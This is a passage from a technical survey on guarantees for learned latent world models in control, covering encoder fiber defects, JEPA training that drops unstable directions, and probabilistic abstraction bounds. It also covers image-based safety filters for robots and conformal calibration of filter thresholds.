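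In the two-coordinate system with c = 0 and negative a, the x2 direction is unobservable and growing, and it enters h with weight −0.5, so the test fails. With c = 0.001, every direction is observable and the test passes. But the theorem also requires the state to stay bounded, and no feedback of the form u = −kz achieves that when |c| is below a². Passing the test therefore doesn't mean that retaining a little of the hidden coordinate is enough in practice.

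A cartpole shows the same failure. Suppose the encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but discards the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so the latent model can be exact. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same pole state. One cart started at rest in the center, and the other started 1.5 meters away, moving at 0.5 meters per second. The latent histories were identical, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

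*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) studies a related problem in ordinary control, where a filter enforces a safety constraint but does not constrain other internal states. It gives conditions under which those states stay bounded. The filter's commands can make those states diverge, whereas the hidden coordinate in the two-coordinate example grows without any input.

### Learned cartpole encoders

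To test whether the defect is useful for learned encoders, Mootz and colleagues estimated it for the two sets of 30 cartpole encoders from the previous section. Each encoder has two latent coordinates and was trained to support a linear model of the latent motion and to imitate an expert controller. One set retains the cart's position because of an additional safety-readout loss, which penalizes errors in a linear estimate of that position from the latent value. Both sets were trained on the same 40 runs of 8 seconds. The function h is 1 − |position|/2, which reaches zero at the end of the track.

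| | Without readout loss | With readout loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in reading the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a non-vacuous bound at α = 4 | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is non-vacuous if the two margins add up to less than the barrier's maximum value, which leaves some latent values where the theorem would give h ≥ 0. The cart left the track with one encoder that lacked the readout loss, and the researchers excluded that encoder from the count.

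The latent-model error did not predict which encoders would have a usable bound. It was somewhat higher on average for encoders trained with the readout loss, but its range overlapped with that of encoders trained without it. The estimated defects of the two groups did not overlap. The readout loss did not make the encoders worse at imitating the expert.

The encoders trained without the loss kept some information about the cart's position, probably because the expert uses it. Their typical error was 14 centimeters on a 4-meter track, but the defect depends on the worst pair of states on a fiber, and a low average error is weak evidence about that pair.

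All 29 encoders kept the cart on the track in every test run, so the count of 0 out of 29 doesn't mean they were unsafe. The bound is also conservative, because the researchers had already lowered each barrier until it was below h at every visited state before they subtracted the estimated defect. In the excluded case, though, the barrier was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

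The researchers estimated the defect in two ways and kept the larger value. One estimate compares visited states with nearly equal latent values, and the other searches along a fiber for states with lower h. The search can miss separate pieces of a fiber, which can make the estimate too low, or include states that no trajectory reaches, which can make it too high. The encoders received the true physical state as input, and training used the true states and an expert that knows them. A system that works from camera images has neither the true states nor such an expert, and its latent space usually has far more than two dimensions. Mootz and colleagues present the estimate as a design-stage diagnostic and did not build a safety filter with it.

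### How prediction training can lose unstable directions

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary training need not preserve the growing directions, which makes the linear test more important. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, trains an encoder together with a network that predicts the next latent value from the current one and the action. To prevent collapse, training adds a loss that keeps the latent values spread out. The paper analyzes SIGReg, a version of this loss that pushes the latent values toward a standard Gaussian distribution.

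One of their examples has a growing coordinate g and a decaying coordinate s, and both respond to the action u:

g(k+1) = 1.25·g(k) + u(k), s(k+1) = 0.85·s(k) + 0.6·u(k).

Suppose the encoder has one latent coordinate and keeps only s. The next latent value is then exactly predictable, because it doesn't depend on g. If the values of s in the data follow a Gaussian distribution, rescaling them also brings the SIGReg loss to its minimum. Training then can't reduce the loss any further, even though the encoder has discarded the growing coordinate g. No controller that uses only the latent values can stabilize the system, by the same argument about two runs with identical latent histories.

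An encoder that kept only g would let the model predict just as exactly, so the prediction loss doesn't favor s. In the experiment, the data may have favored s, because the starting states varied 30 times as much along s as along g. This imitates real data collection near an unstable equilibrium, where operators avoid large deviations. The trained model's estimate of the growing direction was far off, and a controller designed from the latent model failed to stabilize the system.

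As a remedy, Toso and colleagues add an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains another network to reconstruct a sequence of H actions from the first and last latent values. If different actions lead to different states but the encoder merges those states, the network can't determine which actions occurred. They prove that for a linear system with sufficiently varied actions, exact reconstruction is possible only if the encoder keeps every direction that the actions can reach within H steps. This requires at least as many latent coordinates as there are numbers in the action sequence.

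That last requirement restricts the theorem severely. With H = 1, the encoder that keeps only s passes, since u(k) = (s(k+1) − 0.85·s(k))/0.6 recovers the action exactly. The reachable direction is a mixture of g and s, so s alone is enough to detect it. With H = 2, the actions reach both directions, but exact reconstruction then needs two latent coordinates, so there is no compression. For any linear system with a single input, the theorem likewise guarantees that the encoder keeps the growing directions only when the latent space has enough dimensions to represent everything the input can influence.

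Another of their results suggests why the loss can help with fewer coordinates. As H increases, the growing directions dominate the effect of the actions. In the example, a unit action at the first of five steps adds 1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4 to g by the end, but only 0.6 · 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.3 to s. If noise or imperfect training limits how precisely the network can read the latent values, g tends to be the more useful coordinate to keep, though not always. With exact data, the two encoders would reconstruct independent, equally varied actions equally well.

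In the experiments, the remedy worked well for encoders trained from scratch. On a simulated cartpole, using camera images and state measurements, a standard linear controller designed from the latent model succeeded in none of ten trials after training with SIGReg and in all ten with the inverse-dynamics loss. But planners that searched over action sequences with the SIGReg models succeeded in nine or ten of ten trials. Those models, which had 192 latent coordinates for a state of four numbers, had evidently kept enough information to balance the pole but were inaccurate near the upright position. The low-dimensional linear examples are therefore better evidence of lost directions than the cartpole result.

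Adding the loss to an existing encoder was less reliable. Toso and colleagues froze two pretrained image encoders and trained only a small network on top. One of six training configurations with iBOT gave a linear controller that always succeeded, while all six with DINOv2 failed completely. Near the upright position, DINOv2 turned small changes in the state into latent changes 22 to 26 times as large, which made the motion hard to model.

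### Hazards that the actions cannot influence

An inverse-dynamics loss preserves what the actions affect, but a safety requirement may concern something else. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a one-step version of the loss as its only protection against collapse. In one test, the images contained one dot that moved with the actions and another that moved at random. The latent values varied in only two directions, which matched the controlled dot's position, and the encoder ignored the random dot. The paper presents this as an advantage because random background motion is usually a distraction. But if the requirement were to avoid the random dot, each fiber would contain both collisions and safe states.

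The encoder in *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) explicitly separates the two kinds of information into a controllable part with 128 coordinates and an uncontrollable part with 64. The planner uses only the controllable part. On a simulated arm, with two moving rectangles at the edge of the image, this method succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 10% for the method of Ivashkov and colleagues. The design assumes that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part, and Byrd and colleagues note that a person working next to the robot would require an extended model. The person's position would belong in the part that the planner ignores, so the controllable part alone wouldn't be enough to verify that the robot keeps a minimum distance from the person.

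*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) measured this kind of loss. Each synthetic image contained a small patch in one of two states. The state changed at random and the actions didn't affect it, but the correct action depended on it. After training, a linear classifier predicted the patch's state from the latent value with 51% accuracy for plain latent prediction and 52% for an inverse-dynamics loss with random actions, where guessing would give 50%. Raising the number of latent coordinates from 16 to 1,024 increased the accuracy for plain prediction only to 56%, so the loss wasn't caused by too few coordinates.

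Training the encoder to reconstruct the whole image preserved the patch perfectly, but it also preserved everything irrelevant. A loss based on reward labels also reached 100% accuracy, and it kept only features that affected the reward. Labeling 2% of the transitions gave 77% accuracy, and labeling 5% gave 100%. Like the safety-readout loss, the reward loss works by giving the encoder a signal about the quantity that matters. The inverse-dynamics loss could also preserve the patch, but only when the actions in the training data depended on the patch, as they would if an expert had chosen them.

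## Bounds for systems with random behavior

Requiring every trajectory to satisfy the specification is too strict for many systems with random disturbances. If gusts of wind can push a drone off course, some possible trajectory, however unlikely, hits an obstacle. One can instead consider the probability that a trajectory satisfies the specification. A latent model is then useful if it gives nearly the same probability as the original system. Most known bounds on the difference between these probabilities hold only on average.

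### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such systems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states x, actions a, labels, and a transition function P(x′ | x, a) that gives the probability of each next state x′. It usually has a reward R(x, a), whose total an agent tries to maximize. A policy chooses an action based on the current state. Once the policy is fixed, every temporal formula has a definite probability of being true.

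The bounds below apply to a discounted version of that probability, with a discount factor η between 0 and 1 (the usual symbol, γ, already stands for the latent-model error). A trajectory that satisfies a reach-avoid specification by reaching the target at step t scores ηᵗ, and any other trajectory scores 0. The value V(x) is the average score over trajectories from x. With η = 0.99, arrival at step 10 scores 0.90 and arrival at step 100 scores 0.37. Equivalently, V(x) is the probability of success if the run breaks off at each step with probability 1 − η, which for η = 0.99 gives an average length of 100 steps.

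A discounted value is never higher than the true probability, so it is a cautious estimate of the chance of reaching a goal but understates the risk of a failure. A policy that always fails at step 200 has a discounted failure probability of only 0.13.

### A finite latent model of a trained policy

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start from a policy a neural network has already learned by trial and error in an environment with unknown equations. They train an encoder E that turns each state into a string of 9 to 16 bits, which allows between 512 and 65,536 latent states. They also train transition probabilities between the strings and distill the original policy into a new one, which learns to imitate it while choosing actions from the string alone. The result, a VAE-MDP, is a finite MDP, so probabilistic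 model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can compute its latent value V̄(z). The guarantees apply only to the distilled policy.

The encoder reserves one bit for each atomic proposition and copies the state's labels into these bits, so all states on a fiber have the same labels and the latent regions are exact. In the two-variable system, adding such bits to the sum encoder would separate the unsafe state (0.5, 0.5) from the safe state (0.9, 0.1). The method needs a rule that computes the labels from the state whenever the encoder runs.

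The 2021 method often collapsed to a single latent state unless training included several extra terms. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) replaced the training objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. They observed no collapse, and distillation was up to ten times faster.

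The new version, called WAE-MDP (2023), also corrects a flaw in the transition probabilities. The older model drew each bit of the next latent state independently. If the next state is the goal with probability 1/2 and unsafe with probability 1/2, independent bits give a probability of 1/4 that it is both and 1/4 that it is neither. WAE-MDP draws the bits one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones.

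### Two losses and what they bound

Two averages measure how well the latent model fits the original system. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the true reward R(x, a) and the latent reward for E(x) and a. The transition loss L_P is the average total variation distance between two distributions over the next latent state. One comes from taking a step in the original system and encoding the result, and the other comes from the latent model. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

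Both averages are over the stationary distribution of the distilled policy, which is the long-run share of time it spends in each state. Delgrange and colleagues assume that the MDP is ergodic, so that this distribution exists and doesn't depend on the starting state. Episodic training meets this assumption because each episode ends with a reset. They also assume that rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and that the encoder preserves labels.

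For discounted reach-avoid specifications, the bound is

average of |V(x) − V̄(E(x))| ≤ η·L_P / (1 − η).

The proof considers a single transition. Before the outcome is decided, V(x) equals η times the average of V at the next state, and V̄ follows the same rule with the latent probabilities. The gap between V and V̄ at x is therefore at most η times the average gap at the next state, plus η times the total variation distance at x. Under the stationary distribution, the current and next states have the same distribution, so the average gap G is the same at both. Averaging the inequality gives G ≤ ηG + η·L_P, and solving for G gives the bound.

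For total discounted reward, the bound on the average gap is (L_R + ηK·L_P)/(1 − η), where K limits how much the latent value can vary between states. Probabilities vary by at most 1, so K = 1 for reach-avoid. With η = 0.99, a transition loss L_P of 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.1, but a loss of 0.01 gives 0.99. For any loss above about 0.0101, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

The gap between the true and latent failure probabilities can come close to the bound. Suppose the real system never fails, but the latent model gives failure a probability of p at every step, so that L_P = p. The true discounted failure probability is 0 and the latent one is ηp/(1 − η + ηp). For p = 0.001 the gap is 0.09, close to the bound of 0.1. For p = 0.01 it is 0.50.

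Delgrange and colleagues prove the same bound for the bisimulation distance, which measures how differently two states behave. This distance is 1 if the states' labels differ. Otherwise it is η times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, computed using the bisimulation distance between individual states. States at distance zero are exactly bisimilar. In the example with p = 0.001, the real state and its latent counterpart are 0.09 apart. The bisimulation distance limits the difference in many discounted temporal properties, so a single estimate of L_P covers all of them.

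### Estimating the losses

The true transition probabilities are unknown, so L_P has to come from samples. At each recorded step, one looks up the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next, and subtracts it from 1. The average over T steps is the estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, the estimates of both losses are within ε of their expected values with confidence 1 − δ if

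T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²).

Delgrange and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which takes about 33,400 steps. But at η = 0.99, the bound multiplies any error in L_P by 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 in L_P makes the bound useless. Determining the bound to within 0.1 takes about 3.3 million steps.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples, but consecutive steps of one run are correlated. If the policy stays in one part of the state space for a long time, a whole run can give a misleadingly low estimate. The stated confidence therefore holds only with widely spaced samples or a correction for the correlation.

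The procedure estimates an upper limit on L_P that can be much higher than L_P. Suppose the next latent state is one of two states, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the latent model gives both probabilities exactly. Then L_P is 0, but the estimate is 1 − 0.99² − 0.01² ≈ 0.02, which is enough to make the bound vacuous at η = 0.99.

Delgrange and colleagues mention this effect as one reason for their high estimates. But in a deterministic environment, the encoded next state is a single value, so the estimated quantity equals L_P, and a high estimate reflects real differences between states with the same latent value. In the two-variable system, the states with x1 + x2 = 1 move to sums spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.8. With latent cells of width 0.1, these sums fall in three cells equally often, so any latent model gives the correct cell an average probability of 1/3, and the loss is 2/3.

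### Five control tasks

Both papers tested the same five simulated control tasks. In the 2021 paper, most transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper treats these losses as limits on the value difference, but its own bound multiplies them by η/(1 − η), which gives limits of about 20 to 59 at η = 0.99.

The table shows results for Delgrange and colleagues' 2023 version, with the bound calculated from the measured loss at η = 0.99. The last column is the discounted failure probability they computed in the latent model.

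| Task | State variables | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound | Latent failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

None of these bounds limits a probability. The model checker's result is correct for the latent model, but the losses are too large to transfer it to the original system.

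In the original environments, the distilled policies earned about as much reward as the original policies. The difference between the latent and observed discounted reward ranged from 0.04 for LunarLander to 4.3 for Pendulum. This supports using the latent models to predict reward, but the paper doesn't compare the failure values with observed failures.

Discounting also makes the failure values look more reassuring than they are. CartPole's 0.032 could mean a 24% chance of failing at step 200. In Acrobot, a policy fails if it doesn't swing a double pendulum up to a target height before the episode ends. If an episode lasts 500 steps, a policy that always fails has a value of only 0.0066, so a value of 0.0022 could mean that the policy fails in a third of all episodes.

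### Rare states and changes of policy

A transition loss of 0.001 can come from a small error everywhere, or from a completely wrong prediction in a region that the policy visits once in a thousand steps and no error elsewhere. In the second case, the loss gives no useful guarantee for a trajectory that starts in that region.

Delgrange and colleagues do give a bound for two individual states x and y with the same latent value. Their values differ by at most

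η·L_P/(1 − η) · (1/ξ(x) + 1/ξ(y)),

where ξ is the stationary probability of a state. If the policy spends 1% of its time in each state, a loss of 0.001 gives a limit of about 20. In a continuous space, a single state usually has probability zero, which makes the limit infinite. The losses therefore can't rule out a fiber where most states are safe and a few rare ones lead to failure.

Rare states become more important when the policy changes. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an agent that almost never takes one action. That action leads to a region where all rewards are negative, but the latent model wrongly gives part of it a reward of 20. The data contain so few visits to this region that the error hardly affects the losses, but a planner that uses the model will choose the action every time.

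In another example from the paper, the encoder merges two states because they have nearly the same value under the old policy. Suppose the agent reaches the first state 90% of the time and the second 10%. A new action earns 2 in the first and loses 20 in the second. If the agent switches to this action after seeing only the gains, it averages 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 20 = −0.2.

Delgrange and colleagues limit how far each update can change the policy. The new probability of any action must be between 2 − C and C times the old one, for a constant C between 1 and 2. After a larger change, the old loss estimates are unreliable for the new policy, so one has to measure the losses again.

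### "Eventually" and "always" without a discount

As η approaches 1, the bound η·L_P/(1 − η) grows without limit. The earlier example shows why. A system that never fails satisfies □safe with probability 1, but a latent model that fails with probability 0.001 at each step satisfies it with probability 0.

Ergodicity causes a separate problem because a trajectory of an ergodic process almost surely returns infinitely often to every region with positive stationary probability. "Eventually goal" then has probability 1 for any such goal, and "always safe" has probability 0 if the unsafe region has positive stationary probability. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore ask whether the agent reaches the goal before the episode ends, and they treat the reset as an unsafe state.

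Another bound applies from the start of an episode. If N is the average episode length and L_P is the transition loss, the gap is at most N·L_P/(1 − η). For N = 100 and η = 0.99, the transition loss must be below 0.0001 for the bound to be useful.

For goals that the agent must reach within the episode, the factor 1/(1 − η) is unnecessary. The total variation distance is the smallest probability that two random outcomes differ when they are drawn jointly, and such a joint draw is called a coupling. If the real and latent steps are coupled to achieve this minimum, the two processes can disagree about the goal only if the coupling fails, meaning the outcomes differ, at some step in the episode. The expected number of failures is at most N·L_P, so the two success probabilities differ by at most N·L_P, even without a discount. For N = 100, a loss of 0.001 limits the gap to 0.1. The measured losses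 are far too high for this bound to be useful.

### Combining policies for separate rooms

Delgrange and colleagues then combined latent models to solve longer tasks. An agent has to cross a grid of rooms to reach a target while avoiding moving adversaries. The layout of the rooms is known, but the transition probabilities inside them are not. The researchers trained four policies, one for each exit direction, and learned each policy together with its latent model instead of distilling it afterwards. A planner then chooses which exit to take, and the only memory it needs is which room the agent came from. Discounted values can be combined across rooms because leaving one room after i steps and the next after j steps gives a discount of ηⁱ · ηʲ = ηⁱ⁺ʲ.

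The guarantees for single rooms don't carry over directly, because the planner changes how often the agent enters a room in each possible state. The combined bound corrects for this with a factor equal to the largest ratio between the entry probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 1,000 states, the factor is about 10⁴¹. The theorem shows that the combined error approaches zero as the losses do, but it gives no usable bound for rooms of realistic size.

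The measured transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78. The table compares the discounted values from the latent model with those observed in simulation, at η = 0.99.

| Rooms | Lives | Success rate | Latent value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

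The predicted value is higher than the observed value in every row, by a factor of 1.8 in the first and about 760 in the last, although the paper describes the two as close. Much of the error comes from underestimating how long success takes. In the second row, the successful runs must have taken at least 420 steps on average, but the latent value corresponds to certain success after 83 steps.

The method worked better for building a controller. An ordinary learning algorithm trained on the whole nine-room grid failed to learn the task, even with extra rewards for approaching the target. The published version, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), adds a test with images from the video game Doom.

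### Reduced models with an error limit at every step

If the equations of a random system are known, one can bound the error at every state instead of on average. The usual approach first replaces the system with a reduced-order model, which has fewer variables. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls these models infinite abstractions because they still have infinitely many states. A second stage therefore divides the reduced space into cells.

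As in approximate bisimulation, the outputs of related states differ by at most ε. With random behavior, the relation can fail, but a suitable coupling preserves it at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. To check a formula, one shrinks its regions by ε, as Fainekos and colleagues did for robots, and subtracts the chance that the relation fails from the probability of satisfying the formula. Over N steps, that chance is at most Nδ.

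*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which compares verification tools for random systems, describes how the SySCoRe toolbox reduced a building's heating model from four variables to two and divided the reduced space into 2,000 × 2,000 cells. With tolerances of ε = 0.1 and 0.022 for the two stages, δ was 0.0054 and 0, respectively. The controller satisfied its specification with a probability of about 0.97, and the whole calculation took 40 seconds. Adding up δ = 0.0054 for each step lowers the probability by at most 5.4 percentage points over ten steps, but the total exceeds 1 after 186 steps, so this simple sum can't support an unlimited "always" either.

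The tolerance ε helps explain why this δ is so much smaller than the transition losses of the learned models. Delgrange and colleagues treat any two different latent states as completely different, so a prediction that lands in a neighboring cell counts as fully wrong. SySCoRe allows a small difference in position and accounts for it in the specification. Its example also has only four variables and known equations, while the learned models are estimated from samples.

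Other methods deal with unknown equations without relying on averages. Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Formal Synthesis of Unknown Systems via Robust Simulation Relations*, assume only some parameters are unknown. They use data to find a set that contains the true parameters with a chosen confidence, then design one controller that works for the whole set. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, need only noisy samples of transitions and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant. Like the model that Jackson and colleagues built from Gaussian processes, their finite model gives each transition an interval of probabilities. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that such a model gives a valid lower bound on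 the probability of satisfying a specification, but not the exact probability.

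## Safety constraints in image-based world models

All the specifications so far have used regions with formulas, such as a square in the plane or a minimum distance between two cars, but some requirements have no formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) considers failures such as spilling the contents of a bag. In one task, a robot arm must pick up an open bag of candy. The full state would include the shape of the bag and the position of every candy, but the robot receives only camera images and the position of its own arm.

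A world model combines an encoder for the images with a network that predicts the next latent state from the current latent state z and the robot's action. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ learns to give negative values to the latent states of failed images. The region where ℓ is negative stands in for the unsafe region, and the safety requirement becomes □(ℓ(z) ≥ 0).

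This labeling is weaker than the sound one described earlier, which treats a latent value as unsafe if any state that maps to it is unsafe. If one in a hundred images with nearly the same latent value shows a spill, an ordinary classifier makes the fewest errors by labeling them all safe.

### Filters that override unsafe actions

A failure can become unavoidable before any image shows it. A latent reachability filter therefore computes a value function V, the lowest value that ℓ will take from now on if the robot acts as safely as possible:

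V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f_z(z, a)) }.

Suppose a cart is rolling toward a wall at distance ℓ. In each step it moves by its current speed and can then slow down by 1. From distance 5 at speed 3, the hardest braking takes it to distances 2, 0 and −1. So V is −1 although ℓ is still 5, and the cart should have started braking at distance 6.

For images, reinforcement learning approximates V by trial and error inside the world model and also trains a fallback policy to keep V high. At run time, the filter computes V at the predicted next latent state. The robot follows its ordinary task policy if V is above a small threshold and switches to the fallback otherwise.

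This switching can stop the robot from completing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) instead uses V as a latent barrier. The filter considers only actions that don't let V fall too quickly and picks the one closest to the proposed action. A classifier makes this difficult because its output is nearly constant on safe images and drops abruptly at a failure. V then has almost the same value for a careful lift and a risky one until it is too late to correct the motion.

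Their remedy is a training penalty that makes ℓ change gradually between safe and failed latent values. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of V is at most a fixed multiple of that of ℓ, so a smooth ℓ is enough for a smooth V. The theorem requires η·L < 1, where η is the discount factor used in learning V and L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. With η = 0.9999, which Kim and colleagues use for similar filters, the dynamics may stretch distances by only about 0.01% per step.

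They also train V partly on actions from the task policy, since a V trained only on cautious actions is inaccurate for the actions it later evaluates. The table shows the results of each method's 60 attempts to lift the bag of candy.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
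| Barrier with smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The smooth barrier doubled the success rate. If 60 independent attempts produced no spills, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%.

With these filters, the constraint is fixed during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose it later by supplying an image of the outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain part of a table. It trains another network so that the similarity between two latent values reflects how closely the objects' positions match in the two images. V takes the latent value of the constraint image as a second input, and during training any recorded image can serve as the constraint. The method assumes that the user's image resembles one from the training data.

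The fallback policy was tested on a simulated car with three state variables, a system simple enough to calculate exactly which starting states were safe. From 250 safe starting states, the fallback kept the car out of the chosen region in 92% of cases, compared with 91% for a filter trained for a single fixed region. In the remaining cases, the learned policy failed even though a safe sequence of actions existed.

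None of these filters has been proven to keep the robot safe. A proof would have to show that ℓ is correct for every state on a fiber, that the world model's error has a known bound, and that V satisfies its equation at every latent value. Training establishes none of these conditions, and Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on learned components rules out formal guarantees.

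### Hazards that the camera doesn't show

Some of the remaining spills in the candy task happened because the cameras couldn't see inside the bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy report that one or two candies occasionally fell out, and that worse failures occurred when the bag's open end was out of view.

Kim and colleagues distinguish two such problems. In an estimation gap, as in the wax-heating task described earlier, the current image doesn't show whether the system is safe. In a prediction gap, the image shows a failure once it has happened, but earlier images don't show that an action will cause it. In their example, a robot tips an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice.

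Kim and colleagues measure an estimation gap by estimating how much an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label. If 10% of images are unsafe, the label's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.47 bits. A classifier that outputs "safe" for every image is right 90% of the time but removes none of this uncertainty. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and calculate the share of the uncertainty that its predicted probabilities remove. For the wax, this share was 22% with color images and 80% with infrared images, although the classifier's accuracy was 87% and 97%, respectively. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better classifier might remove more.

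In a simulated version of the task, a car heats up inside a hot zone, but the color image shows the damage only after the car has left. The filter trained on color images learned to keep the car in the zone, where it overheated without any image showing a failure.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues trained a world model that receives only color images but must also reconstruct the infrared images. On the real robot, the resulting filter lifted the pan off the hotplate in all 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for ordinary training on color images. The color images still removed only 15% of the uncertainty, and the temperature at which the robot lifted the pan varied widely, so the extra training helped the filter choose the right action but did not help it time that action. Because the task policy always left the pan on the hotplate, a filter that always lifted it immediately would also have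 scored 20 out of 20.

To test for a prediction gap, Kim and colleagues run the world model 16 steps ahead without new images and compare the predicted safety labels with the real ones. In the rice experiment, a model with only color images and a model with an added touch sensor had nearly the same overall score (0.988 and 0.991 out of 1). But when their predictions differed, the model with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time.

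In more than half of 50 real spills, the color-only model had given the action that caused the spill a failure probability below 20%. The model with the touch sensor did so in only one. A filter that uses the color-only model therefore needs a much lower threshold to block such actions.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses such a threshold from held-out failures, so that the filter accepts a new failure with probability at most δ. Each action has a score, such as its predicted failure probability, and the filter accepts actions whose score is below the threshold. The procedure has three steps:

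1. Collect n failures that played no part in training, and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply δ by n + 1, round down to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

Suppose nine recorded spills have scores 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and δ is 20%. Then k = 2 and the threshold is 0.1. The filter accepts a tenth spill only if its score is below 0.1, which means it ranks lowest or second lowest of the ten. If the tenth spill is equally likely to have any rank, this happens with probability 2/10.

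The last step assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. This holds if the old and new failures are independent draws from the same distribution. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, because a poor one leads to a threshold that makes the filter reject more actions that are safe.

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues used the 50 spills and δ = 12%. Since 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, which was 0.02 for the color-only model and 0.24 for the model with the touch sensor. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

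| Model | Full bottle: robot poured | Empty bottle: robot poured |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | 14% | 18% |
| Color and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let through about as many spills as intended, but the color-only filter did so by rejecting most pours. It accepted full and empty bottles at nearly the same rate because calibration can't supply the missing information about what is in the bottle.

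The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that might have been collected. With 50 failures and k = 6, about one set in twenty gives a threshold whose true miss rate is above 20%. The method also needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded failures, which is 49 for δ = 2% and 999,999 for δ = one in a million.

The guarantee for a temporal specification depends on whether each score covers a whole run or a single action. Kim and colleagues take one score from each run that ended in a spill, so their bound applies to a whole run. If each score covers a single action, the bound applies only to that action. Over 60 actions with δ = 2%, the individual bounds add up to 120%, which guarantees nothing about □safe.

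Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the threshold for how similar an image must be to the constraint image to count as a failure. The guarantee covers this similarity score, but their filter applies the threshold to V. They assume the error in V is negligible.

### Overlap and refused actions

Calibration fixes the share of accepted failures for any encoder, so encoders differ in how many safe actions the filter refuses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using logged transitions labeled safe or hazardous. The fiber defect is not useful here because, with only two labels, it reaches its maximum as soon as one fiber contains both.

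They group similar latent values and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Consider a log with three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 40 |

Cells B and C contain hazards and hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.5.

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least the overlap, which is defined as the share that lie in cells with a logged hazard. A filter that refuses only these cells refuses exactly this share, so the bound can't be improved.

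A single hazard can change the result greatly. If the filter is allowed to miss the one hazard in cell B, which is 2.4% of all hazards, the share of safe transitions it has to refuse falls from 50% to 20%. The overlap also depends on cell size and would fall to zero if every transition had its own cell. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but not as an absolute measure.

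Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three designs in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball toward a goal, and a block stands in a different place in each episode. The encoder receives camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either immediately or while braking afterwards. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

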